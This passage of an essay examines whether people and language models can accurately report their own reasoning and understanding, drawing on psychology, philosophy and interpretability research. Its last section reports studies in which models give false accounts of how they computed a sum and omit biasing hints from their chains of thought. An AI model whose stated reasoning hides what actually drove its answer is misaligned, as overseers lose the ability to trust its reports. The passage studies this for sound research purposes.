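Ericsson and Simon support this with a dispute about card sorting. Two psychologists, Verplanck and Oskamp, had people sort illustrated cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. When the researchers rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or closely related rule only 48% of the time. This gap doesn't show that people knew more than they could say, because someone who has no idea of the rule will still get half the cards right. If people knew the answer for 44% of the cards and guessed the other 56%, they would sort 44% + 28% = 72% correctly. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials, although they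 may have followed the rule because they had just announced it.

The way researchers ask also makes a difference. People who have learned to associate word A with B, and B with C, find it easier to learn A with C. In early studies, nobody seemed aware that B had helped. Dean and Martin showed people each word again after the task and asked exactly what had come to mind. Most people reported using at least one of the linking words. Fewer did so after ten extra rounds of practice, which suggests that practice had made the link automatic. A similar question might have helped the students who answered "Tide" report more of their thinking.

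Ericsson and Simon also point out an overlooked detail in Maier's experiment. The people who didn't mention the moving cord were those who said the solution had come to them in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. Perhaps the first group recognised the solution so quickly that they had no intermediate step to remember, which would explain why they left out the real hint. The people who credited the useless decoy must have been inferring, and on this point Ericsson and Simon agree with Nisbett and Wilson.

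Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than it first seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can accurately report some things, such as what they are attending to and the intermediate results of their thinking, and these exceptions cover most of what Ericsson and Simon claim. Ericsson and Simon also concede that they can only speculate about what participants attended to in the experiments they are trying to explain.

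Later research gives Ericsson and Simon's advice some support. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people revealed more about their decisions when they spoke during them than afterwards, though saying more isn't the same as being accurate. Thinking aloud can also slow people down and change how well they do even simple addition. Later reports can still be good. Morris and colleagues asked people general questions after 100 choices, which Ericsson and Simon would not recommend, and people still did well. Ericsson and Simon do allow for this when someone uses the same procedure throughout, because the person may know the procedure and not need to recall individual trials.

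Researchers have continued to criticize the methods. In a 2014 critical review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks examined how researchers measure awareness. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and philosophers now tend to accept that people's advantage in knowing what influenced them is smaller than most non-psychologists assume.

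### Weak choices and misleading feedback

Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests that people should invent more when they have less to remember. In *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021), Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider tested a related idea with a version of choice blindness that used brain recordings. Thirty people looked at two overlaid, half-transparent images, a face and a spiral, and chose one to concentrate on. A computer inferred their choice from electrical signals recorded at the scalp. The screen then showed them the image the computer had detected or, a quarter of the time, the other one. The participants, who knew that the screen might mislead them, then reported which image they had chosen and how confident they were.

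People's reports agreed with the computer 71% of the time after accurate feedback and 57% of the time after false feedback. False feedback misled them most when the brain signals favouring one image were weak and variable, and they tended to stick to their original choice when the signals were strong and steady. After false feedback, people were right less often when they felt confident (46%) than when they didn't (66%).

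The computer's mistakes complicate this result. In training, when the researchers told people which image to concentrate on, the computer identified it correctly only about 78% of the time. Whenever it was wrong in the main experiment, its "false" feedback was true, and someone who confidently agreed with it would have counted as confabulating. If the computer made more mistakes when the signals were weak, those mistakes could produce much of the pattern. Rebouillat and colleagues looked for such a link in practice trials and didn't find one, which makes this explanation less likely. The experiment also tested only whether people knew what they had chosen, not whether they knew why.

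If weak preferences make people easier to fool, they should be harder to fool about things they know well. Rebouillat and colleagues cite earlier studies in which choice blindness was rare for familiar options such as known brands. They also describe a study in which people noticed many more switches when the experimenter seemed flustered by a computer fault. People apparently rely on what they are told about their choices partly because they trust the person telling them. The original card trick fits the weak-preference explanation less well, since people missed switches between dissimilar faces as often as between similar ones. But faces that look very different can be almost equally attractive, so similarity is a poor measure of how strongly someone preferred one.

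In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated a choice blindness experiment with guided interviews that helped people describe how they had chosen. They argued that such interviews can give people access to their own cognitive processes. An interviewer's help may bring back details that people had noticed and would otherwise have forgotten, or it may just make them more careful. Either way, the method shows what people can report with skilled help, which most people don't have when they explain a choice.

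### Reasons and causes

A philosopher could accept every experimental result so far and still deny that introspection had failed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in *Philosophy* about the stocking study, argues that introspection is supposed to give people access to the process of deciding, which sceptics have confused with its psychological causes. It also argues that researchers have confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

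People can report their reasons for a choice correctly and still be wrong about its causes. A person's reason is something that seemed to them to count in favour of the choice, such as a finer knit. A cause is anything that made a difference to the choice, whether or not they thought about it. Suppose a shopper looked at several pairs of stockings from left to right, and the last pair seemed finer to her because she saw it last. She is right about her reason if she says she chose that pair because it looked finer, but wrong about a cause if she denies that position affected her choice. Even careful observation of her own thoughts might not have revealed that effect.

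This defence of what she said about the knit works if the pair struck her as finer before anyone asked. The stocking study can't show whether it did. She might have picked a pair without much thought and come up with the knit only when the interviewer asked for a reason. Choice blindness experiments tested this better, and the defence sometimes fails there because some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

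Even with this distinction, giving a reason usually implies a claim about causes. "I chose it because it looked finer" normally means that the finer look made a difference. If the shopper would have taken the last pair anyway, she noticed the look of the knit, but it didn't decide her choice. So a report of a reason can be wrong even if the reason did occur to the person. Morris and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they checked whether the attributes people said they cared about had actually influenced their choices.

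The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar possibility, that people learn about the causes of their behaviour in one way and about their present attitudes and experiences in another, more trustworthy way. We could then use the word "introspection" only for the second. This would make introspection look more reliable, but it wouldn't make anyone's explanations more accurate, and someone who asks why a person chose an option, or how they had an idea, often wants to know about causes. If we used the word only for observing a decision as it happens, we would also exclude the reports in Morris and colleagues' studies, which people gave afterwards, along with most of the best evidence that people know how they choose.

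The distinction does support limiting the report version of the introspective standard to the steps a person took. A pupil can accurately report that she rounded 59 up to 60 without knowing that a poster on the wall gave her the idea.

### When to trust a report

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people report their thinking accurately when whatever influenced them was noticeable and is a plausible cause of what they did. According to Ericsson and Simon, accuracy depends on what people paid attention to and whether they can still remember it. The two accounts often agree, as they do about a pupil who carries a one the way her class always does.

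A pupil's memory of how she did a sum can conflict with her beliefs about how pupils add when she uses a method that nobody taught her. If she worked out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1, her memory would suggest that she rounded, but her beliefs would suggest that she carried. She is most likely to report the rounding if she had to concentrate on it and the teacher asks straight away. If she has done hundreds of these sums, the steps may go by too quickly for her to notice them. And if the teacher waits until the end of the lesson and asks how she usually adds, she may describe what she was taught.

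The form of the question matters too. Ericsson and Simon give the example of asking people whether they broke a problem into smaller goals. Someone can easily say yes without remembering anything about how they solved it. If they immediately name particular goals that fit the problem and the other evidence, the answer is more likely to come from memory. The teacher will therefore learn more from "What did you do with the 59?" than from "Did you carry?" She also shouldn't assume that the pupil skipped a step just because he doesn't mention it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought that a record of someone's thinking aloud was "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

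The teacher can also spoil a report by suggesting an answer. If she says "I see you carried the one" to a pupil who barely noticed how they did the sum, the pupil may agree and be quite sure of it.

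## Can understanding be recognised from the inside?

A teacher who asks "Does that make sense to you?" seems to want something simpler than an account of the steps. The pupil only has to notice whether the sum makes sense to her now, not remember what she did with the 59. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are currently feeling, and the feeling version of the introspective standard relies on this knowledge. But a pupil who correctly reports that the sum seems clear to her could still be wrong to think she understands it.

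### Understanding that one understands

In *Recovering Understanding*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2001) claims that people can know something without knowing that they know it, but that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". She calls this conscious transparency. She also concludes that people troubled by sceptical doubts can trust their apparent understanding more than almost any other state of mind.

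Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, rejects Zagzebski's conclusion that understanding, unlike knowledge, can be recognised from the inside. She reasons that knowledge requires truth, and nobody can establish by reflection alone that a belief about the world is true. Understanding, in her view, is a matter of seeing how things fit together, and it is natural to think that people can see a connection only if it is in front of their minds. Grimm accepts that people who take themselves to understand something can usually say why they think so, and that our understanding of concepts may be as transparent as Zagzebski says.

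In Grimm's counterexample, someone opens a refrigerator, finds it dark and warm, and notices that it is unplugged. They now think they understand why it stopped working. But it may have short-circuited, and someone may have unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. In that case they don't understand why it stopped, although the explanation seems just as clear to them as it would if it were true. One could reply that they still understand something more general, that refrigerators stop without electricity. Grimm points out that this too is a claim about how the world works, and reflection can't guarantee it either.

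The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case. A self-proclaimed psychic sees a stranger trip and believes that he made it happen. His friends and family humour him, so he has some reason to believe in his powers. The explanation makes perfect sense to him, but he has no idea why the stranger tripped.

Zagzebski could say that the psychic has understanding of a kind, since his ideas hang together. She allows that some understanding rests on beliefs that aren't strictly true. For example, the usual figure for how fast objects fall to earth ignores the gravity of everything except the earth, yet for most purposes it helps us more than the complicated truth would. The philosopher Wayne Riggs uses a separate word, "intelligibility", for a grasp of how ideas fit together that doesn't depend on their being true. Intelligibility may well be transparent. But a student can sensibly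 say "I thought I understood this, but my grade suggests I don't", which wouldn't make sense if understanding were only intelligibility. Her teacher also wants to know whether she has the subject right.

Zagzebski adds that understanding belongs to shared practices, which give people ways of finding and correcting their mistakes. Grimm replies that astrology is a practice too, and might feel no different from the inside. The feeling version has a further problem, because if a practice corrects a student by marking her work, she learns that she was wrong from the mark and not from introspection.

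These cases show that people can feel they understand when they don't. The sentence quoted from Zagzebski makes a different claim, that nobody understands without realising it. *Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015) challenges that claim too, using research on infants. When a bean bag flies out from behind a screen and the experimenter then removes the screen, infants of seven to ten months look longer if nobody is there. They seem to have worked out that someone must have thrown it. Grimm thinks they understand why the bag moved, even though they can't put the reason into words and probably can't reflect on their own thinking.

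Some philosophers would deny that this is real understanding, and looking longer is weak evidence of it. Grimm's opponents could also distinguish a simple kind of understanding from a reflective kind that includes being able to give the reason. He doesn't object to the distinction, but says that being able to give reasons would then be a mark of reflective understanding, not of understanding as such. A less disputable case, found in most classrooms, is the anxious pupil who says that she doesn't get fractions, then solves every problem, including unfamiliar ones, and explains to her neighbour why the method works. Her teacher would tell her that she understands fractions better than she thinks, and would probably be right.

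### Explaining a zipper

Counterexamples show that the feeling of understanding can be wrong, but not whether it often is. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments from 2002 in which Leonid Rozenblit and the psychologist Frank Keil tested this with everyday objects. They used examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding to teach people to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. People then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote an explanation in which each step caused the next, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

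Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain something than they had before, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the illusion. Later researchers found it in experts as well as novices, and Mills and Keil studied it in primary-school children (*Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, 2004).

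Almost everyone can picture a zipper's slider going up and the two rows of teeth closing behind it. It is easy to mistake that picture for knowing how a zipper works, until one has to explain why the teeth stay together after the slider has passed and why pulling it down separates them. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. The confusion is easy to make in English, because someone holding a phone and a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" usually wants to know which button to press.

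This explanation also raises a doubt about the experiment. People may at first have rated how well they could use a zipper, perhaps correctly, and only realised what the researchers meant when they had to write an explanation. Part of the drop in ratings would then come from reading the question differently. The training with the scale makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even so, people who misread the question this way felt that they understood without recognising what they understood.

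Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing, such as a zipper, also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things they haven't tried to explain. So the lower ratings can't come only from people finding gaps in what they know about zippers. People may also become more modest in general, in which case the size of the drop is a poor measure of how wrong their first rating was.

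Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete because any event has so many causes. Someone who leaves things out when explaining a zipper may still understand it to some degree. The people in these experiments were under an illusion only if they had claimed to understand more than they did, and their own second ratings suggest they thought they had.

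It matters for the feeling version that they changed their minds by trying to produce an explanation and seeing that it was poor, not by concentrating on their own understanding. A friend reading over their shoulder could have seen that the explanation was poor too. Trying to explain something is a good test of whether one understands it, but people can use the same test just as well on others.

### The feeling in science

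*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists suffer from the same illusion, even though they spend their lives explaining things. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, had already argued that the feeling of understanding is a bad reason to accept a scientific explanation. Galen, the Roman physician, presumably had this feeling when he blamed melancholy on black bile, and the alchemists must have had it too. Ptolemy thought it pointless to ask why heavy objects fall towards the centre of the universe, because he considered it so clearly established that the earth was there.

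Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to hindsight. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Of the people asked three to six months after the trip to recall their predictions, 84% showed hindsight bias. People generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they thought had happened, and lower ones to things they thought had not. Anyone explaining an event is in the same position, because they already know how it turned out.

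Trout suggests a way to demonstrate this over lunch. You tell a colleague that psychologists have found that people are more likely to help someone in trouble when more bystanders are present. The colleague will say that this was obvious and explain why. You then reveal that the psychologists, Darley and Latané, found the opposite. Trout hadn't run this as an experiment and thought it too rude to catch on, but most people will find the colleague's reaction familiar.

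He also blames overconfidence. In a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people answered questions about common causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply about one mistake in a hundred answers, they were right only 73% of the time. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85% to 90% of the time, so they made at least a thousand times as many mistakes as those odds imply.

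Trout can reasonably conclude from this that confidence is a poor guarantee of accuracy. But his evidence doesn't establish his further claim that the sense of understanding is no more common with accurate explanations than with inaccurate ones. In the study of causes of death, people who gave the longest odds were right more often than people who gave 100 to 1. The first group's confidence was far too high, but it still carried some information. His historical examples have a different weakness, because he picked famous mistakes. He acknowledges cases on the other side, such as Darwin, who found natural selection a satisfying explanation of the origin of species and was right. We can't work out how often the feeling is correct from a handful of examples on each side.

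Other research suggests that the feeling of understanding can be a useful sign. Laukkonen and colleagues (2021), in *Getting a Grip on Insight*, found that "aha" experiences predicted correct solutions to problems. The same group had also shown how easily people misattribute the feeling. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), people read factual claims and had to unscramble one word in each. They rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claims were false. Solving an anagram is a real success, but it has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

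The philosophers who defend the feeling of understanding against Trout make fairly modest claims for it. In a 2009 essay, *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding*, Grimm argues that an explanation feels right when it fits what a person already believes about the world, so the feeling is about as reliable as those beliefs. Someone who knows a lot about engines should pay attention when a diagnosis strikes her as right, while Galen's sense of understanding failed him because his beliefs about the body were wrong. Henk de Regt also replied to Trout, defending a pragmatic conception of understanding. But as *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* observes, de Regt and Trout both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. De Regt's defence of understanding therefore gives little support to the feeling.

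If Grimm is right, the feeling of understanding should be most reliable where people regularly find out whether they were right. This fits Rozenblit and Keil's results quite well. Anyone who cooks pasta soon discovers whether they know how, while people can use zippers all their lives without testing their idea of what happens inside the slider. Trout cites a study in which intensive feedback eliminated overconfidence, but he dismisses it because scientists don't get such feedback on their explanations. Pupils often do, at least in arithmetic. A girl whose teacher has marked hundreds of her sums has had plenty of chances to learn when she can trust her feeling that she gets it. But the marking doesn't test whether she understands why carrying works, since she can get all of those sums right without understanding it.

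### "Now I can go on"

The dispute so far has been about how good a sign of understanding the feeling is. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked the more basic question of whether understanding could be an experience at all. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines a teacher who gets a pupil to write out the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on (sections 143 to 155). The pupil might make random slips, or he might repeat the same mistake throughout and write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. Even if he does well, there is no particular number of correct figures that shows he must have understood. Understanding can therefore seem like a state behind the figures, which the teacher has to guess at and the pupil can simply notice.

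To test this idea, Wittgenstein describes someone who suddenly understands. One person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, while another watches and tries to find the rule. Then the watcher says "Now I can go on!" He may have tried out formulas until he hit on n² + n − 1, which gives 1 when n is 1, 5 when n is 2, and so on. He may have noticed that the gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and added 12 to get 41. He may just have thought "I know that one", or felt something like a small intake of breath. Or he may have said nothing, had no particular experience, and simply written 41 and continued the series.

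In that last case he understands the series if anyone does, so the experience isn't necessary for understanding. It isn't sufficient either, because the formula could occur to someone who has no idea how to use it, and someone else could have the feeling of "Now I can go on!" and then get stuck when they try to continue the series.

Wittgenstein returns to the example in sections 179 to 184. Thinking of the formula does justify saying "Now I can go on", but only because the person has learned algebra and has usually been able to continue a series once he had its formula. Nothing in the moment itself provides the justification. Wittgenstein compares the words to a signal, and other people judge whether it was the right one by what the speaker does next. In another example, someone trying to remember a tune suddenly says "Now I know it" and starts to sing, though the whole tune needn't have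 gone through their head in that instant.

A defender of the experience as a standard for understanding could object that the person who got stuck had understood the series and then lost that understanding. Wittgenstein agrees that we sometimes say this, and at other times say that the person only thought he understood. If a fire alarm had gone off just as he picked up the pencil, we would be inclined to believe that he had understood. But the feeling was the same with or without the alarm, so we have to look at all the surrounding circumstances to decide between the two descriptions.

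Suppose psychologists found a subtler experience that everyone who understands the series has and the person who got stuck did not. If it then turned up in someone who continued 29 with 30, 31, 32 and could give no rule that fitted, we would say that he hadn't understood, and that the psychologists had found a good but imperfect sign. Experiences also begin and end, while understanding often persists. Wittgenstein asks whether a person knows how to apply a rule day and night or only while thinking of it. A pupil who understands addition still understands it when she is asleep.

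This argument connects understanding with ability, as Gilbert Ryle did at about the same time. People may still be right nearly every time they say "Now I can go on", just as someone who says "I can lift that" usually can, even though no experience amounts to being able to lift it.

### The man in the Chinese room

The most famous argument against machine understanding, which John Searle published in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), seems to start from what Wittgenstein distrusted, a person's own sense of whether he understands. Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader who is asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program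 could answer such questions, and some people took this to show that it understood the stories.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He speaks English but knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in three batches of it, along with English rules for matching symbols across batches by shape alone. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, and the symbols he passes out by following the rules are answers to those questions. Eventually the rules become so good, and he so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. People also pass him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good. Yet Searle says it is obvious to him that he understands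 the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

Searle in the room does everything a computer does when it runs a program, since a computer also manipulates symbols by rules that take no account of their meaning. Doing this does not make him understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, however good its answers are. This contradicts the view, often associated with Alan Turing, that sufficiently good conversation would show that a machine understands.

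The introspective premise is that Searle doesn't understand Chinese. His answers in Chinese are perfect, so they can't support this premise, and he relies on introspection instead. Although people can be wrong about their own understanding, an observer could easily check this report without taking Searle's word for it. If someone asked him in English what the Chinese story was about, he couldn't tell them. If they passed in a Chinese note saying that the building was on fire, the rules might produce a suitable reply, but he wouldn't leave.

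The argument is weaker when it moves from the man to everything else in the room. According to what Searle calls the systems reply, the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in their head does. The man's report about himself is accurate, but it doesn't answer whether the system understands Chinese.

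Searle found it hard to take seriously the idea that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could form part of something that does, just by being combined with some bits of paper. He also argued against it by supposing that the man memorises the rules and all the stored symbols, does all the work in his head, and can leave the room to work outdoors. The system now contains nothing that isn't in him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

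Memorising the rules removes the paper, but the conclusion also depends on assuming that if anything in the man understood Chinese, he would understand it too and be able to say so. That isn't always true. The split-brain patient who said that the shovel was for the chicken shed couldn't report the snow scene that part of him had responded to. Searle's man has an intact brain, but as Searle describes him, he can't translate between Chinese and English or use what he reads in one when he speaks the other. His sincere "I don't understand Chinese" may therefore come only from the part of him that speaks English.

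This shows only that the man's report can't rule out that the memorised system understands Chinese, not that the system does understand it. In a commentary published with Searle's article, the philosopher John Haugeland imagined a woman whose nerve cells can no longer pass signals to each other, and a tiny, very fast demon who passes the signals for them, so that she talks as before. The demon may not understand a word she says, but it wouldn't follow that she doesn't, and Searle didn't conclude that. He replied that her nerve cells would still have the right causal powers. He may be right, but that is a claim about what brains are made of and can do, and it doesn't rely on what the demon would say about himself.

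Searle used the man's report against other objections too. According to the robot reply, a program might understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms, because its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols and that he would still understand nothing. According to the brain simulator reply, a program might understand if it copied the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in water pipes arranged like those nerve cells, and argued that he would still understand no Chinese. Anyone who thinks the man can't speak for the whole room will also think he can't speak for the robot or the pipes.

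Searle has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's report. *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984) gives it three premises: programs consist entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form, minds have thoughts with meanings, and form alone isn't enough for meaning. It follows that running a program isn't enough for having a mind. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Many readers accept it because they have imagined sitting in the room, and they are then still relying on introspection. But one could also defend it with a theory of what gives symbols their meaning, such as the robot reply's idea that symbols need a connection with the things they stand for. The dispute would then be about how the whole system relates to the world, not about what it is like to be the man inside.

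### Does understanding need consciousness?

There may be a better explanation for why the Chinese room persuades people. When the man reads "hamburger" in English, he has a conscious experience that he doesn't have when he looks at the Chinese squiggles. If that experience is part of understanding, a system without conscious experience lacks that part, however good its answers are.

David Bourget argues for a view like this in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017). He distinguishes believing something from grasping it. A person who has never seen colours can believe that ripe tomatoes are red, because everyone says so, without grasping what she believes. On the inferential theory, grasping a claim means being able to reason with it in the right ways. Bourget argues that the phenomenal theory, on which grasping depends on conscious experience, is more plausible.

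We could teach this woman that ripe tomatoes are the colour of fire engines and blood, that they reflect mostly long wavelengths of light, and that people find the colour warm and conspicuous. She could draw every conclusion about red tomatoes that other people draw. Most of us would still say that she hadn't fully grasped what it is for a tomato to be red, and that seeing one would supply what was missing. More inferences don't seem to help, so what she lacks seems to be experience.

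The case is convincing for colours, but colours are unusual, because how they look is a large part of what they are. Arithmetic seems different, and Bourget's view covers it only if thoughts about numbers also involve experience. Galen Strawson offers some support for this in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagines a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French, both listening to the news in French. They hear much the same sounds, but their experience is very different, and Strawson thinks this is because the Frenchman experiences understanding what he hears. A pupil who sees why 36 and 59 make 95 may likewise have an experience that a pupil who merely recites the total lacks.

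The listeners' experiences plainly do differ in this way. It doesn't follow that the experience is part of the Frenchman's understanding, since it could be one of its effects, as relief is an effect of hearing good news. Suppose also that the woman who can't see colours is a plant biologist who knows that tomatoes turn red because they break down their green pigment and build up a red one called lycopene. She understands why tomatoes turn red much better than most people who have seen them do it. Bourget could fairly say that her explanation includes an idea she hasn't fully grasped. That would make the experience necessary for grasping the idea, but it is less clear that understanding why something happens always requires it. Even if it does, the sleeping pupil who understands addition suggests that the requirement should be that someone would have the right experiences when thinking about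 the subject.

Even if Bourget is right that nothing without consciousness can understand, it doesn't follow that people can tell by introspection whether they understand, which the feeling version also requires. The man who found the refrigerator unplugged and the people who overrated their grasp of zippers were all conscious. They may have been right about what they were experiencing, but they were wrong about refrigerators or zippers, which introspection doesn't cover. If consciousness is one ingredient of understanding, introspection might reveal that ingredient without showing people whether they have the others, such as a true explanation and the ability to use it in a new case.

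Someone could also accept a weaker form of the second claim and reject Bourget's. On this view, the feeling is a fairly good sign of understanding in people who have had plenty of feedback, but understanding itself is an ability that doesn't require any feeling. A machine's lack of the feeling would then be no reason to deny that it understands, just as we don't deny that the person who silently wrote 41 understands the series.

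On Bourget's view, the absence of the feeling would be a decisive reason to deny that a machine understands, but someone would first have to establish that it was absent. People can't do that by imagining themselves in the machine's place, since the man in Searle's Chinese room could tell us only about himself. Simply asking the machine isn't enough either, because its writing that an answer makes sense to it is evidence of experience only if a machine without experience would be less likely to write the same thing.

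## How accurate are language models' reports about themselves?

Nobody can confirm that an answer makes sense to a machine by asking it, but researchers can check many other things language models write about themselves. They can record every activation while a model works, ask it the same question again with one detail changed, or alter its activations and see whether its reports change too. Psychologists can do very little of this with people.

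### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. A language model has a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from earlier ones. Activations are hard for people to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's computation using features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They could then diagram which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, for a given question.

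The diagram for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths. One uses the rough size of the numbers to estimate a total of around 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to features for totals ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, since a total near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a total ending in 5 could be 45 or 135. The model writes 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

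When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This accurately describes the method schools teach, but it is a false process explanation, because the diagram has no step in which the model carries anything. The approximate path arguably has the same effect as carrying, since it arrives at a total in the nineties and not the eighties, but that doesn't make the explanation true. A pupil who estimated the total at about 92 and then corrected the last digit wouldn't be telling the truth if she said she had carried.

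The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating people's written explanations, many of which mention carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its totals were right, which did not require its method to resemble those explanations. When the model reports how it added, it is like a pupil describing what her class was taught. Nisbett and Wilson thought people generally explain themselves this way.

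To test their diagrams, the researchers suppressed or replaced features inside the original model and checked whether its output changed as the diagrams predicted. But the second network is an imperfect imitation, and they say their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the questions they tried. The case is good evidence that a model can add correctly and misdescribe how it did so, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

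### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Claude explained the sum after answering, but many newer models write out their reasoning first. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so if it writes "carry the 1" before it writes 95, the written 1 may help to produce the 9. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the process it describes, though it can also leave out something that influenced the answer more.

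Researchers test for such omissions much as Maier tested people with the moving cord. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, worked multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for a new question. This and similar tricks lowered their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that the researchers reviewed mentioned what had biased the answer.

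Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which their developers had trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A). They asked each question with and without the hint, kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

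Chen and colleagues also trained a model on exercises that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six exercises it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its chains of thought.

Experiments that give a model a hint are in one respect better evidence than Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment, because a researcher can ask the same model the same question twice from the same starting point, with and without the hint, and so identify most of the individual answers that the hint changed.

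But a chain of thought can leave something out without saying anything false. Duncker thought that people's thinking aloud was reliable mainly for what it contained, and the same may be true of a chain of thought. If a model argues for (A) without mentioning the professor, the steps in its argument may still have contributed to the answer, but a reader will take the argument for the whole reason. The percentages come from tests with planted hints on models from early 2025, so they don't show how often an ordinary chain of thought leaves out something important. Later models may do better or worse.

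### A model that guesses its own temperature

It is harder to say what would count as an accurate report about something inside the model than about a hint, which anyone can read in the question. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss two examples in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* In the first, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, including brainstorming and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that Gemini was imitating how human writers describe their work.

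The second example concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model nearly always picks the most likely word at a low temperature and often picks unusual ones at a high temperature. Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high".

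Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as a minimal kind of introspection. Their "lightweight" definition requires only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer. They chose their examples to clarify the definition and didn't measure how often the model was right.

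In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. If she reads it and says she has a fever, the fever has caused an accurate report, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer, just as anyone could have read the sentence about elephants.

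They propose that a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The outsider must have no special knowledge of the situation. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power can record all of a network's activations and study them for as long as necessary. If introspection required information that no outsider could get, no machine could introspect. Under this definition, a machine can introspect if it reports with little computation what others would need much more to find out.

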